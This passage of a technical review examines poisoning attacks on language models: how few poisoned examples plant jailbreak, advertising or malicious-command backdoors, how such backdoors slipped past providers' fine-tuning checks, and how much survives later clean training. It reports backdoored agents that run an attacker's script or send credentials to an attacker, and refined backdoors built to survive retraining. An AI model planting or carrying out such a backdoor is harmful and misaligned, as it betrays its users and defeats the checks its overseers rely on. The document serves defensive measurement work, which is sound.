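| Recommend a fictional chemistry textbook | 10 of 1,000 | 79% |
| Teach a false idea about chemistry | 10 of 1,000 | 43% |
| Recommend a particular VPN | 10 of 1,000 | 69% |
| Exaggerate the privacy a VPN gives | 10 of 1,000 | 22% |
| Import the wrong code library | 200 of 20,000 | 98% |

The original model did none of these things in the team's tests. In a run that varied the amount of poison, the rate with clean data was also 0%, so the ASR and the attack lift are the same for that target. The false ideas were harder to plant than the advertisements, probably because they conflicted with what the model had learned in pretraining. The poisoned training also made the model better at mathematics, which would encourage people to use the dataset. In the VPN experiments, its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 78.0% to 88.2%.

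A chat model is the right starting checkpoint for this attacker because the victim would load one. But none of the attacker's aims requires the model to do something it would normally refuse, so the results can't show whether safety training protects a model against poisoning. They also shouldn't be averaged with results for jailbreak backdoors.

### How many poisoned examples a customer's dataset needs

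In its main fine-tuning experiment, the team behind the near-constant-number paper trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a three-word trigger. Each dataset combined three kinds of example:

| Kind of example | Prompt | Response | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Harmless request | Helpful answer | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Refusal | Harmful question, no trigger | Refusal | Same as the number of poisoned examples |
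| Poisoned | Harmful question with trigger | Compliant answer | Varied |

The team collected the refusals from Llama itself and the compliant answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-turbo. They placed the poisoned examples at random positions, since putting them all first or last changed the results. They trained for one epoch, so the model saw each poisoned example once. They reported the median of five runs.

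An equation that the team fitted to the Llama results shows how little the amount of clean data mattered. In it, $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

The exponent shrinks quickly as $\beta$ grows, which removes the influence of $n$. These values come from the equation:

| Poisoned examples | ASR with 1,000 examples in total | ASR with 100,000 examples in total |
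|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

By this equation, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in the small dataset and 34 in the large one to reach an ASR of 80%. Clean data does dilute the attack when there are only ten poisoned examples, so "near-constant" describes the number needed for a strong backdoor better than the number needed for a weak one. The equation is only a rough guide. The team warns that small changes in the data could produce a different equation. The ASR it predicts also can't exceed 86%, although one model trained with 100 poisoned examples complied with 96% of triggered requests.

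That model also refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a phrase similar to the trigger, so it had learned a backdoor and had not simply stopped refusing altogether.

GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern when fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. It was also trained to answer in German after the trigger, a task that doesn't require overriding a refusal. The ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. Reducing the service's learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

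### Testing on questions the model refuses

Before any training, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* removed every harmful question that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was willing to answer. For the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, it also removed the questions that GPT-3.5-turbo answered. It separately removed training questions that resembled test questions, so that the model couldn't score well by memorising.

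The filter prevents old behaviour from counting as a successful attack. Suppose a chat model answers 20 of 100 harmful questions and refuses 80. After poisoning, it answers the same 20 plus 72 of the others when the trigger is present. The ASR on all 100 questions is 92%, but that includes the 20 the model already answered. The filter keeps only the 80 it refused, where the ASR is 90% and every success is a change in behaviour. The filter also makes the poisoned training examples more useful, because a compliant answer to a question the model already answers does little to teach it the trigger.

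An experimenter who copies this practice should sample several answers to each question, since a model that refuses once may comply the next time. The filtered rate covers only questions the model refused. In the example above, the attack changed the answers to 72% of all harmful questions, not 90%. Comparing two checkpoints requires a set of questions that both refuse.

The filter doesn't replace the clean-trained twin. It establishes that the starting checkpoint refuses the questions, but clean fine-tuning may change that.

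### The attacker behind the near-constant result

The near-constant-number paper titles this experiment "Backdoors during safety instruction fine-tuning", although both chat models had already been through that stage. The refusals in the dataset preserved behaviour the models already had, whereas a developer's first safety data would have to teach a model to refuse.

The result best represents a third party who gets a few dozen examples into an honest customer's dataset, but it can also represent a malicious customer who hides a backdoor from the provider's tests. In either case, the attacker would probably have to supply more than the poisoned examples. A company that fine-tunes a model on its support conversations has little reason to include harmful questions with refusals, so the attacker would probably have to add those too. An attack with 50 poisoned examples would then require 100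 insertions.

If the attacker leaves the refusals out, the 2023 results suggest that the model would comply with harmful requests in general, which the customer or provider would be more likely to notice. An experiment with no added refusals would measure that risk directly.

### Whether existing refusals make the attack harder

Llama-2-7B-Chat lost its safety within a few updates in the experiments above, so an aligned chat model's refusals may not make a jailbreak backdoor harder to plant than in a base model.

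Qi, Panda and colleagues explain this by arguing that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to request $x$, and let $h_1$ be its first token. The model's probability of giving the whole answer is

$$\pi(h\mid x) = \pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_{>1}$ is everything after the first token. Safety training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor. The model then rarely starts a harmful answer, but if it does start one, it may well finish it. The team calls this "shallow safety alignment".

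Several of their measurements support this account. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the Llama 2 base model's answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, without any safety training. When they started the chat model's answer with the first five tokens of a harmful one, its rate of harmful answers rose to 42.1%.

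They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the loss at each position in the response. The loss and the gradient were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so training changed the start of the answer most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The strongest evidence that safety behaviour depends mostly on the first few tokens comes from an intervention by Qi, Panda and colleagues. They changed the SFT loss to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's, while constraining later tokens only weakly. With this loss, training on harmful examples produced an ASR of 4.6% instead of 88.9% on Llama, and the backdoor's ASR fell from 90.9% to 10.9%.

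Overriding refusals took little training in these models, so after a full training run, existing refusals probably reduced measured success only slightly, if at all. The reduction may be larger when there is very little poison or the learning rate is low, because the run may end before the first tokens of the model's responses have changed enough. Measuring before any later clean training biases the results upward, and existing refusals would probably do little to offset that bias after a full run.

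Other safety training may reach deeper into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that introduces the training pairs in stages. The staged version suppressed tokens at positions 20 to 100 of unsafe responses 2.7 times as strongly, averaged over three models. A chat model with deeper safety training might require more poison, though the evidence so far is mixed. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a version of Llama to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. It resisted attacks that supply the start of the answer but was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, although in several cases the ASR was lower than for the original model.

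The term "shallow alignment" describes a model's output better than its internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted a harmful answer with the tokens that normally begin the assistant's turn. The model's internal activity at those tokens showed that the content was harmful, and this signal became clearer further into the answer. Poisoned fine-tuning may therefore leave the signal in place but stop it from affecting the model's output.

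### What harmless fine-tuning does by itself

Both Qi teams also fine-tuned chat models on ordinary datasets that contained no attack. The table shows the rate of harmful answers before and after this fine-tuning. Dolly is a general instruction dataset like Alpaca, SAMSum contains summaries of chats, SQL Create Context contains database queries, and GSM8K contains mathematics problems.

| Clean dataset | Model | Before | After |
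|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| SAMSum | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| SAMSum | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| SQL Create Context | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 15.4% |
| SQL Create Context | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| GSM8K | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 3.3% |
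| GSM8K | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 2.9% |

If a poisoned SAMSum fine-tune of Llama produces an attack success rate of 25%, the poison might account for almost none of it, whereas on Gemma it would account for most of the same rate. Li and colleagues also found in 2026 tests that harmless examples alone could compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models, so the problem isn't limited to the chat models of 2023.

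Three measurements on the same triggered prompts separate the two effects:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{start}} = \left(\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{start}}\right) + \text{Lift}$$

The term in brackets is the effect of clean fine-tuning. In an invented example, the starting checkpoint complies with 2% of triggered requests, the clean twin with 24% and the poisoned model with 91%. Clean fine-tuning accounts for 22 points of the increase and the poison for the other 67. The 22-point increase is similar to the one for Llama and SAMSum.

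The twin's training data should include the untriggered refusals and leave out only the poisoned examples, because refusals can have a large effect of their own. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples, with no trigger in either set, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Without the refusals, the twin might comply too often, which would make the measured lift too small.

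Clean fine-tuning can change other behaviour too. "Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" compared the original Llama with a model fine-tuned without poison and one fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples. In a test of excessive caution, the original refused 6% of the harmless questions, the clean fine-tune 29% and the poisoned one 39%. On an easy science test, they scored 95%, 50% and 75% respectively. Someone who compared only the original and poisoned models would have blamed the poison for changes that clean fine-tuning also caused.

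### Providers' checks

In experiments on open weights, usually nobody inspects the poisoned training file or the tuned model. This is realistic for a customer who downloads the weights, but a customer of a fine-tuning service faces checks that these experiments leave out.

Microsoft documents two checks for fine-tuning on Azure. It scans the training data for harmful content and fails the job if any exceeds a set severity. After training, it tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a similar test of the finished model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, violence and hate. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail. OpenAI evidently screens training files too, since a customer in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked* complained that it had rejected a harmless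 dataset as an "unsafe training file".

A scan of the training data may miss a few poisoned examples among thousands, and the later test may not include the trigger, so a backdoor could get past both. In 2023, OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi, Zeng and colleagues uploaded, even though GPT-4 gave all of them the highest harmfulness rating when the team asked it to rate them. The providers have since added checks, so this result no longer describes their services.

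In Bowen and colleagues' 2024 experiments, OpenAI's scan of the training data stopped only one dataset. The test after training was stricter but inconsistent. It blocked every version of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that the team had trained on harmful requests, and also a GPT-4o mini trained only on harmless book extracts. It passed a GPT-4o with a near-maximum score for political bias. It also blocked none of the models trained on the code backdoor, although most of them hadn't learned it. Rewording the harmful examples could also get an attack through.

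Bowen and colleagues could not test the models OpenAI blocked, so their GPT results leave out some of the most harmful ones. An average over only the models that passed would underestimate how readily models learn from poison and overestimate how often an attacker ends up with a working model. Experimenters should therefore report the share of fine-tuning jobs that pass as well as the ASR of the resulting models. If 2 of 10 jobs pass and those models average 90% ASR, the attacker's overall rate is 18%, counting blocked jobs as zero.

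The pass rate can also change without notice. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated a job with the same dataset, settings and random seed, and the new model failed a safety test that the earlier one had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to fix the problem. Researchers using a fine-tuning service should record the date of every job and run the clean twin at the same time as the poisoned model.

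Experiments of this kind on OpenAI's models may soon be impossible, because OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform. It has closed the platform to new users and will let existing users create jobs only for the coming months. Researchers who work with open weights could add their own versions of the checks by scanning the dataset with a moderation model and testing the tuned model on harmful requests that don't contain the trigger. They would have to choose the pass thresholds themselves and should report results with and without the checks.

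## Training on after the poison and measuring what survives

A customer usually deploys a fine-tuned model as it is, but a developer who has trained on a contractor's poisoned SFT data usually goes on to preference training and reinforcement learning. Those later stages can remove a backdoor that worked almost perfectly after SFT, or bring out one that a test of the SFT checkpoint would have missed.

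### Calculating retention

Retention is the share of an attack's lift that remains after later clean training. If $\text{Lift}_s$ is the attack lift after stage $s$, and $s=0$ is the stage that contains the poison, then

$$\text{Retention}_s = \frac{\text{Lift}_s}{\text{Lift}_0}$$

The twin has to go through the later stages too, because they change how often it complies. The numbers in this table are invented.

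| | Poisoned model | Clean-trained twin | Attack lift | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After poisoned SFT | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 100% |
| After clean DPO | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 50% |
| After clean reinforcement learning | 25% | 5% | 20 points | 40% |

Dividing the raw attack success rates would give a retention of 33% after DPO instead of 50%, because DPO also removed compliance that the poison never caused. Reinforcement learning preserved 20 of the remaining 25 points, or 80%, so retention across the whole pipeline was 50% × 80% = 40%. An experimenter who saves and tests a checkpoint after every stage can therefore tell which stage weakened the attack.

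The test prompts, the judge and the sampling settings have to stay the same throughout. Retention is unreliable when the first lift is small. If the lift grows from 2 points to 4, retention is 200%, but the change may be noise, so papers should report the lifts along with the ratio. Even if none of 250 triggered prompts succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3% with 100 prompts.

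### Clean preference training after poisoned SFT

Sanderson and colleagues ran the most direct test of what happens to a contractor's poison when the developer keeps training. Their SFT dataset had 24,500 examples: 20,000 from Alpaca and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. They express SFT poison as a share of the refusals, so 2% means 90 examples, or 0.4% of the whole dataset. They trained for one epoch, and those 90 examples were enough for an ASR above 90%.

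The team then trained each model on the harmlessness portion of HH-RLHF, using either DPO or a reward model and PPO. When this preference data was clean, the ASR fell to near zero in all four models, Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. On the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B, the ASR was 0% after clean DPO even when the team had poisoned 180 of the refusals (4%).

This clean stage, however, trains directly against the attacked behaviour. According to *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the harmlessness portion has 42,393 training pairs, more than nine times the number of refusals in the SFT data. Each pair rewards the model for preferring the less harmful of two responses. A developer's preference data usually covers many other subjects, and would contain little that trains against a backdoor that makes the model switch to German or recommend a brand. The result is good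 evidence that heavy harmlessness training can suppress a jailbreak backdoor, but weak evidence about other backdoors or lighter safety training.

The choice of trigger may also have made the backdoor easier for the clean stage to remove. "I need an honest answer, no games" is an ordinary sentence that a user might add to any request, so a model that learns to refuse harmful requests more firmly may easily learn to refuse those ending with the trigger too. A strange string of characters might stand out more and make the backdoor more likely to survive, but the team used only natural phrases.

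The paper's model names also don't make clear whether the team started from base or chat versions. If they were chat versions, the Qwen models had already been through safety training, and clean DPO may only have had to restore refusal behavior they had already learned. Anyone using these results as evidence about base models should first check the model identifiers in the paper's released code.

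The team read the answers and counted any that agreed to the request as successful attacks, even harmless ones such as "I'm here to help with that request", so the count can overstate how well the attack worked. To capture severity, they also scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data. After clean preference training, the scores for triggered and untriggered prompts largely overlapped, so both measures indicate that the backdoor had stopped working.

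### Counting examples instead of percentages

Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned both stages and concluded that an attacker with a fixed budget does best to split it between the two stages. They calculate the budget by adding a percentage of the 4,500 refusals to a percentage of the preference pairs, even though 1% is 45 refusals but about 424 pairs. The table converts their Qwen3 1.7B results to counts, assuming that they used all 42,393 pairs.

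| Poisoned SFT examples | Poisoned DPO pairs | Total by percentage | Total by count | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 (4%) | 0 | 4% | 180 | 0% |
| 0 | 636 (1.5%) | 1.5% | 636 | 92.8% |
| 23 (0.5%) | 424 (1%) | 1.5% | 447 | 100% |
| 90 (2%) | 212 (0.5%) | 2.5% | 302 | 60.8% |
| 0 | 848 (2%) | 2% | 848 | 100% |

The conversion strengthens one of the paper's comparisons. The split attack in the third row beat the attack on DPO alone with about 190 fewer poisoned examples, so the few SFT examples were unusually valuable. The conversion also invalidates another comparison, in which the paper presents the attack in the fourth row as weaker despite a "greater total budget". That attack used about a third fewer examples than the split attack that reached 100%.

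The paper also can't show that splitting the poison beats putting it all into SFT. An SFT attack would have to poison 14% of the refusals to match the DPO attack's 636 poisoned pairs, and the SFT attacks in the table stop at 4%. Clean DPO might have suppressed the larger attack too, but testing that would take a separate experiment.

Even with equal counts, the SFT attack would take more work, because the attacker has to write a harmful answer, while a preference attacker only has to add a trigger and swap two existing responses. The learning rate was also ten times higher in SFT than in DPO, which may partly explain why so few SFT examples made a difference.

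Sanderson and colleagues call their main finding the "single-attacker illusion": each attack looks negligible on its own but becomes dangerous in combination. This describes the SFT attack well but the DPO attack poorly, since 636 poisoned DPO pairs achieved 92.8% without the SFT attack.

### Poisoned reward models need help from SFT

The PPO results fit the idea of combined attacks better. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data (about 2,120 pairs) had almost no effect on the language model when the SFT data was clean. The same reward-model poison succeeded in the larger models when combined with 90 poisoned SFT examples. In Llama-3 8B, about 23 poisoned SFT examples were enough to make triggered answers clearly more harmful, according to the clean reward model's scores.

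PPO can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes samples, and the SFT poison may have taught the model to produce them. The same applies to the main attack by Rando and Tramèr, because their SFT data also contained the poisoned examples.

Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack even when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 10% of the reward model's data. They attribute this to a capacity threshold below which a model can't keep the backdoor through PPO, but one resistant model is weak evidence for a threshold. The paper also labels a grid of successful PPO attacks as results for Qwen3 1.7B, which it calls "entirely resistant". The label is probably a mistake, and the grid probably comes from a larger model.

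The DPO and PPO runs also differed in more than the algorithm. The team trained all the weights in DPO but used LoRA for PPO, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model was three times as strong in PPO.

The combined attacks also depend on a shared trigger. When the team gave the SFT and DPO attackers different triggers, the clean reward model scored Llama's answers at an average of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. In the PPO version, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect. Two attackers who don't know about each other would therefore gain much less than one attacker who can reach both datasets.

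### Backdoors that enter during pretraining

Poison in the pretraining data has to survive every later stage. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters and then gave them SFT and DPO. It tested four attacks: denial of service, changing the model's beliefs, jailbreaking it and stealing its prompt. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of the four still had a measurable effect after both stages. Denial of service persisted with only 0.001% poisoned. SFT and DPO can therefore leave a backdoor in place, though the remaining effect may be much smaller than the original one.

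Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through more training stages. They pretrained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into command-line agents with clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. The backdoor makes the agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. One trigger was a type of file path that could occur in a normal request, and the other was a rare string of symbols. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

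| Trigger | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Low | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | Low | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The rate was low after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format in which the agent receives requests. The backdoor appeared after SFT taught the model that format. A researcher who tested only the pretrained checkpoint would have concluded that the attack had mostly failed, so measuring early can understate an attack as well as overstate it.

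For the same reason, dividing by the lift after pretraining would give a retention figure far above 100% here. It makes more sense to measure retention from the first stage at which the model can express the behaviour. Measured from SFT, the file-path backdoor's retention through DPO and GRPO was about 101%.

These percentages count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. Hu and colleagues argue that this suits an agent that meets the trigger many times. It makes the numbers much higher than an ordinary ASR, however. If every prompt has the same chance $p$ of success on each attempt, and attempts are independent, then

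$$\text{ASR}_{32} = 1-(1-p)^{32}$$

A rate of 92.7% corresponds to $p \approx 7.9\%$. If some prompts are easier than others, the average single-attempt rate must be higher than 7.9%, and it could be as high as 92.7%. The paper reports single-attempt rates separately, and those are the better figures for comparing this attack with others.

The 32-attempt measure can also hide a decline. If the single-attempt rate fell from 30% to 10%, the 32-attempt rate would fall only from nearly 100% to 96.6%, so the file-path results alone can't establish that DPO and GRPO left the backdoor unchanged. The rare-string results also changed little, and they are more informative because they are far below 100%.

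Hu and colleagues' controls were strong. Models pretrained without poison never produced the command, whether or not the prompt contained a trigger, so the attack lift equals the attack success rate (ASR). Poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts on test prompts without the trigger.

The clean DPO stage in this experiment used safety preferences from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sanderson and colleagues used to suppress their jailbreak. Training on it rewards harmless answers to people's questions but teaches an agent little about which commands to run, which could explain why it left this backdoor intact. But Hu and colleagues also used far more poison. Their smallest attack, at a rate of 0.0005%, used 2,500 documents, so a rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000, compared with 90 examples in the SFT attack. We therefore can't separate the effect of the payload from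 that of the amount by comparing these two papers.

How the attacker wrote the poison also mattered. The results above come from documents that state the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. When the poison consisted of example conversations instead, the final rate for the file-path trigger was 3.2%. So if one poison design does not survive, that is weak evidence that a pipeline is safe.

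Results also varied between training runs. The rare-string figures in the table are averages of three runs, but one of those runs finished at 20.0%, so the other two averaged about 6%. Two experimenters with one run each could therefore have reported retention figures that differed by a factor of about three. The 1.4% that remained at the lowest poison rate comes from a single run, and it was higher than the 0.8% that remained at a poison rate twenty times greater.

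### Whether larger models retain more

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack was stronger in larger models. After GRPO, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion one and 92.7% for the 4-billion one.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite pattern for a different kind of attack. They studied an attacker who posts comments on public websites to make future models favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They pretrained models of five sizes on data that included such text, then ran clean SFT on chat and safety examples. Their score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The lifts below are the increases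 in this score over a clean model of the same size at the same stage when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens are poisoned.

| Parameters | Lift after pretraining | Lift after SFT | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
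| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

All five models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it during SFT. The last two rows are based on very small lifts, and each company comparison used only 20 held-out test items, so little can be concluded from the difference between 4% and 14%. The broader decline also appeared with a tenth or a hundredth as much poison.

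The two papers' results are compatible. Hu and colleagues' size trend describes final success, which combines how well a model learned the backdoor with how much of it survived. Graf and colleagues measure these separately. Graf and colleagues' attack also has no trigger, so ordinary chat training can affect the preference directly, whereas a backdoor's trigger seldom occurs in clean data. Neither paper tests models close in size to those that large developers release.

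### Backdoored weights that someone else trains further

A developer or customer can also inherit a backdoor by downloading a tampered model. Zhan and colleagues simulated this with three Qwen coding models. They trained each model to send a file of credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the model further, as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of clean SFT on successful coding sessions, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

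They also refined a second version of each backdoored model before release so that the backdoor would better survive clean training. The table gives the share of 100 triggered test sessions in which the model issued the attacker's command.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor at release | After clean SFT | After clean RL | Refined backdoor after clean SFT | After clean RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
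| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

SFT caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and reinforcement learning weakened it little further. Zhan and colleagues note that earlier work, including the near-constant-number paper, also found that clean fine-tuning weakens backdoors. They also cite *Malice in Agentland*, in which reinforcement learning improved the agents' ordinary performance and left the ASR essentially unchanged.

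Reinforcement learning sometimes seemed to strengthen the attack. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the session, the ordinary backdoor in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%, and the refined one in the 7B model rose from 34% to 42%. With 100 sessions per test, changes of this size could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the increases are reproducible.

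The position of the trigger mattered more than reinforcement learning. The 7B model's ordinary backdoor worked in 20% of sessions when the trigger appeared at a random point and in 2% when it appeared at the first opportunity. An experimenter who tested only the second case would have concluded that the backdoor was almost gone.

The 30B results are weak evidence about what successful training does to a well-hidden backdoor. The tampering reduced the number of benchmark tasks that model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, so a developer who tried it would probably have noticed that something was wrong. The developer's training didn't help, and the model finished with 14 tasks solved. The 7B model is the better test because it improved during reinforcement learning.

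In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined jailbreak backdoors in chat models that are later retrained for safety. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ASR of an ordinary SFT backdoor fell from 95.2% to 0.0% after this retraining, much as in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. They then tested their own backdoor, which they had made harder for safety training to distinguish from normal refusals. MMLU-Pro in the table below is a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

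| Safety retraining | ASR of the new backdoor | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.2% |
| 3 epochs | 98.1% | 42.3% |
| 5 epochs | 85.6% | 41.8% |
| 7 epochs | 4.3% | 38.1% |

A paper would report retention of nearly 100% if it stopped after three epochs of clean training, but about 4% if it continued to seven. Retention therefore depends on both the attack and the amount of clean training, so a curve over several amounts is more useful than one number. The capability score belongs next to that curve, because a developer may be unwilling to lose nine points to remove a backdoor that nobody has detected.

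Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the kind of intervention. Safety retraining eliminated the backdoor in the ordinary backdoored model, but removing a share of the model's weights instead left its ASR at 74.0%, and storing the weights at lower precision left it at 97.1%. The team also tested a public Mistral 7B checkpoint with a backdoor of the kind described in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. That model's ASR was 92.0% after safety retraining and 0.0% after the removal of weights.

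P-Trojan, a 2026 method by Cui, Han and colleagues, targets models that their users fine-tune repeatedly. According to Zhan and colleagues, the attacker chooses the trigger so that training on ordinary tasks and training on the backdoor push the model in similar directions.

All of these methods require control over the training of the released model, which a contractor or annotator doesn't have. The high retention of a refined backdoor is therefore a poor estimate of how well the effects of poisoned SFT data survive, even when both experiments use the same clean training afterwards.

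### Why some backdoors survive

Zhan and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account of what clean SFT does to a backdoor. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the attacker's behaviour after the trigger. One step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights against the gradient of the clean loss, $g_{\text{clean}}$. If $g_{\text{bd}}$ is the gradient of the backdoor loss, then to a first approximation

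$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}^{\text{after}} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}^{\text{before}} - \eta\, g_{\text{bd}}^{\top} g_{\text{clean}}$$

The clean step weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposing directions (so their dot product is negative), strengthens it if they point partly in the same direction, and does almost nothing if they are nearly perpendicular.

The gradients opposed each other in all three ordinary backdoored models, which is consistent with the steep fall during SFT. The backdoor's strength at release also mattered. Among variants of the 7B model with a product close to zero, ASR after clean SFT was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest. The approximation covers a single step, and the gradients change as training continues, so it can help in choosing what to measure but does not predict the final result.

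The ASR at release doesn't show a backdoor's strength, because it has already reached its ceiling. Zhan and colleagues measured a backdoor loss about 30 times lower in the refined 7B model than in the ordinary one. The ordinary model's backdoor already worked in 100% of test sessions, but only the refined model's backdoor kept most of its effect after further training. Experimenters who want to predict retention should therefore record the backdoor loss as well as the ASR.

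The same account could also explain the difference between the jailbreak and command-line experiments. A clean pair in harmlessness training starts with a request much like the attacker's and pushes the model toward the opposite response, so its gradient probably opposes the backdoor's. Clean command-line tasks don't include the attacker's trigger or reward or punish the attacker's command. Nobody measured the gradients in either experiment, so this is an inference.

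Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may preserve backdoors for a related reason, since it changes the probability of things the model does during training. Zhan and colleagues' models never issued the malicious command in 100 untriggered test sessions, so if the training tasks also lacked the trigger, the command would rarely have appeared and been penalized. A developer could elicit the command by putting the trigger into the training tasks, but would have to know the trigger first.

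These explanations imply that retention after a jailbreak attack will tend to be low if the clean stages use only harmlessness data, and high if they use only coding tasks. To estimate what a particular developer's pipeline would do, the experimenter should copy its data mixture, number of updates and learning rate, not just the names of its stages.

### Suppression and removal

If the ASR is zero after clean training, the backdoor may be gone, so that the model is no easier to attack than an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned. Or the clean training may have only suppressed the backdoor, leaving some trace in the weights from which further training could restore it.

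Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it, because a previously poisoned model needs less poison in the next stage. But the preference data in those runs was poisoned from the start, so no clean training came first to suppress the backdoor. The runs show that a later attack needs less poison when the SFT backdoor is intact, and they provide little evidence about what remains after clean DPO.

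The paper's three-stage experiment is a better test, and it suggests the opposite. The team poisoned SFT, ran clean DPO and then ran PPO with a reward model in which 5% of the data was poisoned. The same combination without DPO had revived the backdoor in the larger models, but with DPO in between, the attack failed in both Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Clean DPO had evidently removed most of what the attack depended on, though it could still have left a weaker trace that a stronger attack would exploit.

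In the same experiment, a backdoor planted during DPO persisted through PPO, but the reward model was also poisoned in that run. The result therefore doesn't show whether a DPO backdoor would survive clean reinforcement learning, which is the question that matters most for a dishonest annotator.

Zhang and colleagues also compared a backdoored model's predictions for the first word of its answer with and without the trigger. Safety retraining brought the two sets of predictions closer together as the ASR of one backdoor fell from 97.1% to 14.4%. This is consistent with the model having partly stopped responding to the trigger, but the team treats it as a correlation, not proof of the cause.

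A relearning test would distinguish suppression from removal more directly. After the clean stages, the experimenter gives the formerly poisoned model and its clean-trained twin the same small doses of new poison with the original trigger. If the first model reaches an ASR of 50% after 10 poisoned examples and the twin needs 40, the earlier attack must have left something behind. If both need about 40, the test shows no trace of it. Repeating the test with a new trigger would show whether the first model kept the specific backdoor or just became easier to poison in general.

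Before using compute on retraining, an experimenter can look for weaker signs that the poison survived. Sampling many answers to each prompt can detect a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred answers, and moving the trigger can reveal one that a single test format misses. The backdoor loss can reveal still smaller differences, because it changes even when the model never produces the attacker's response in the test. The experimenter needs to compare all three measurements with those from the twin.

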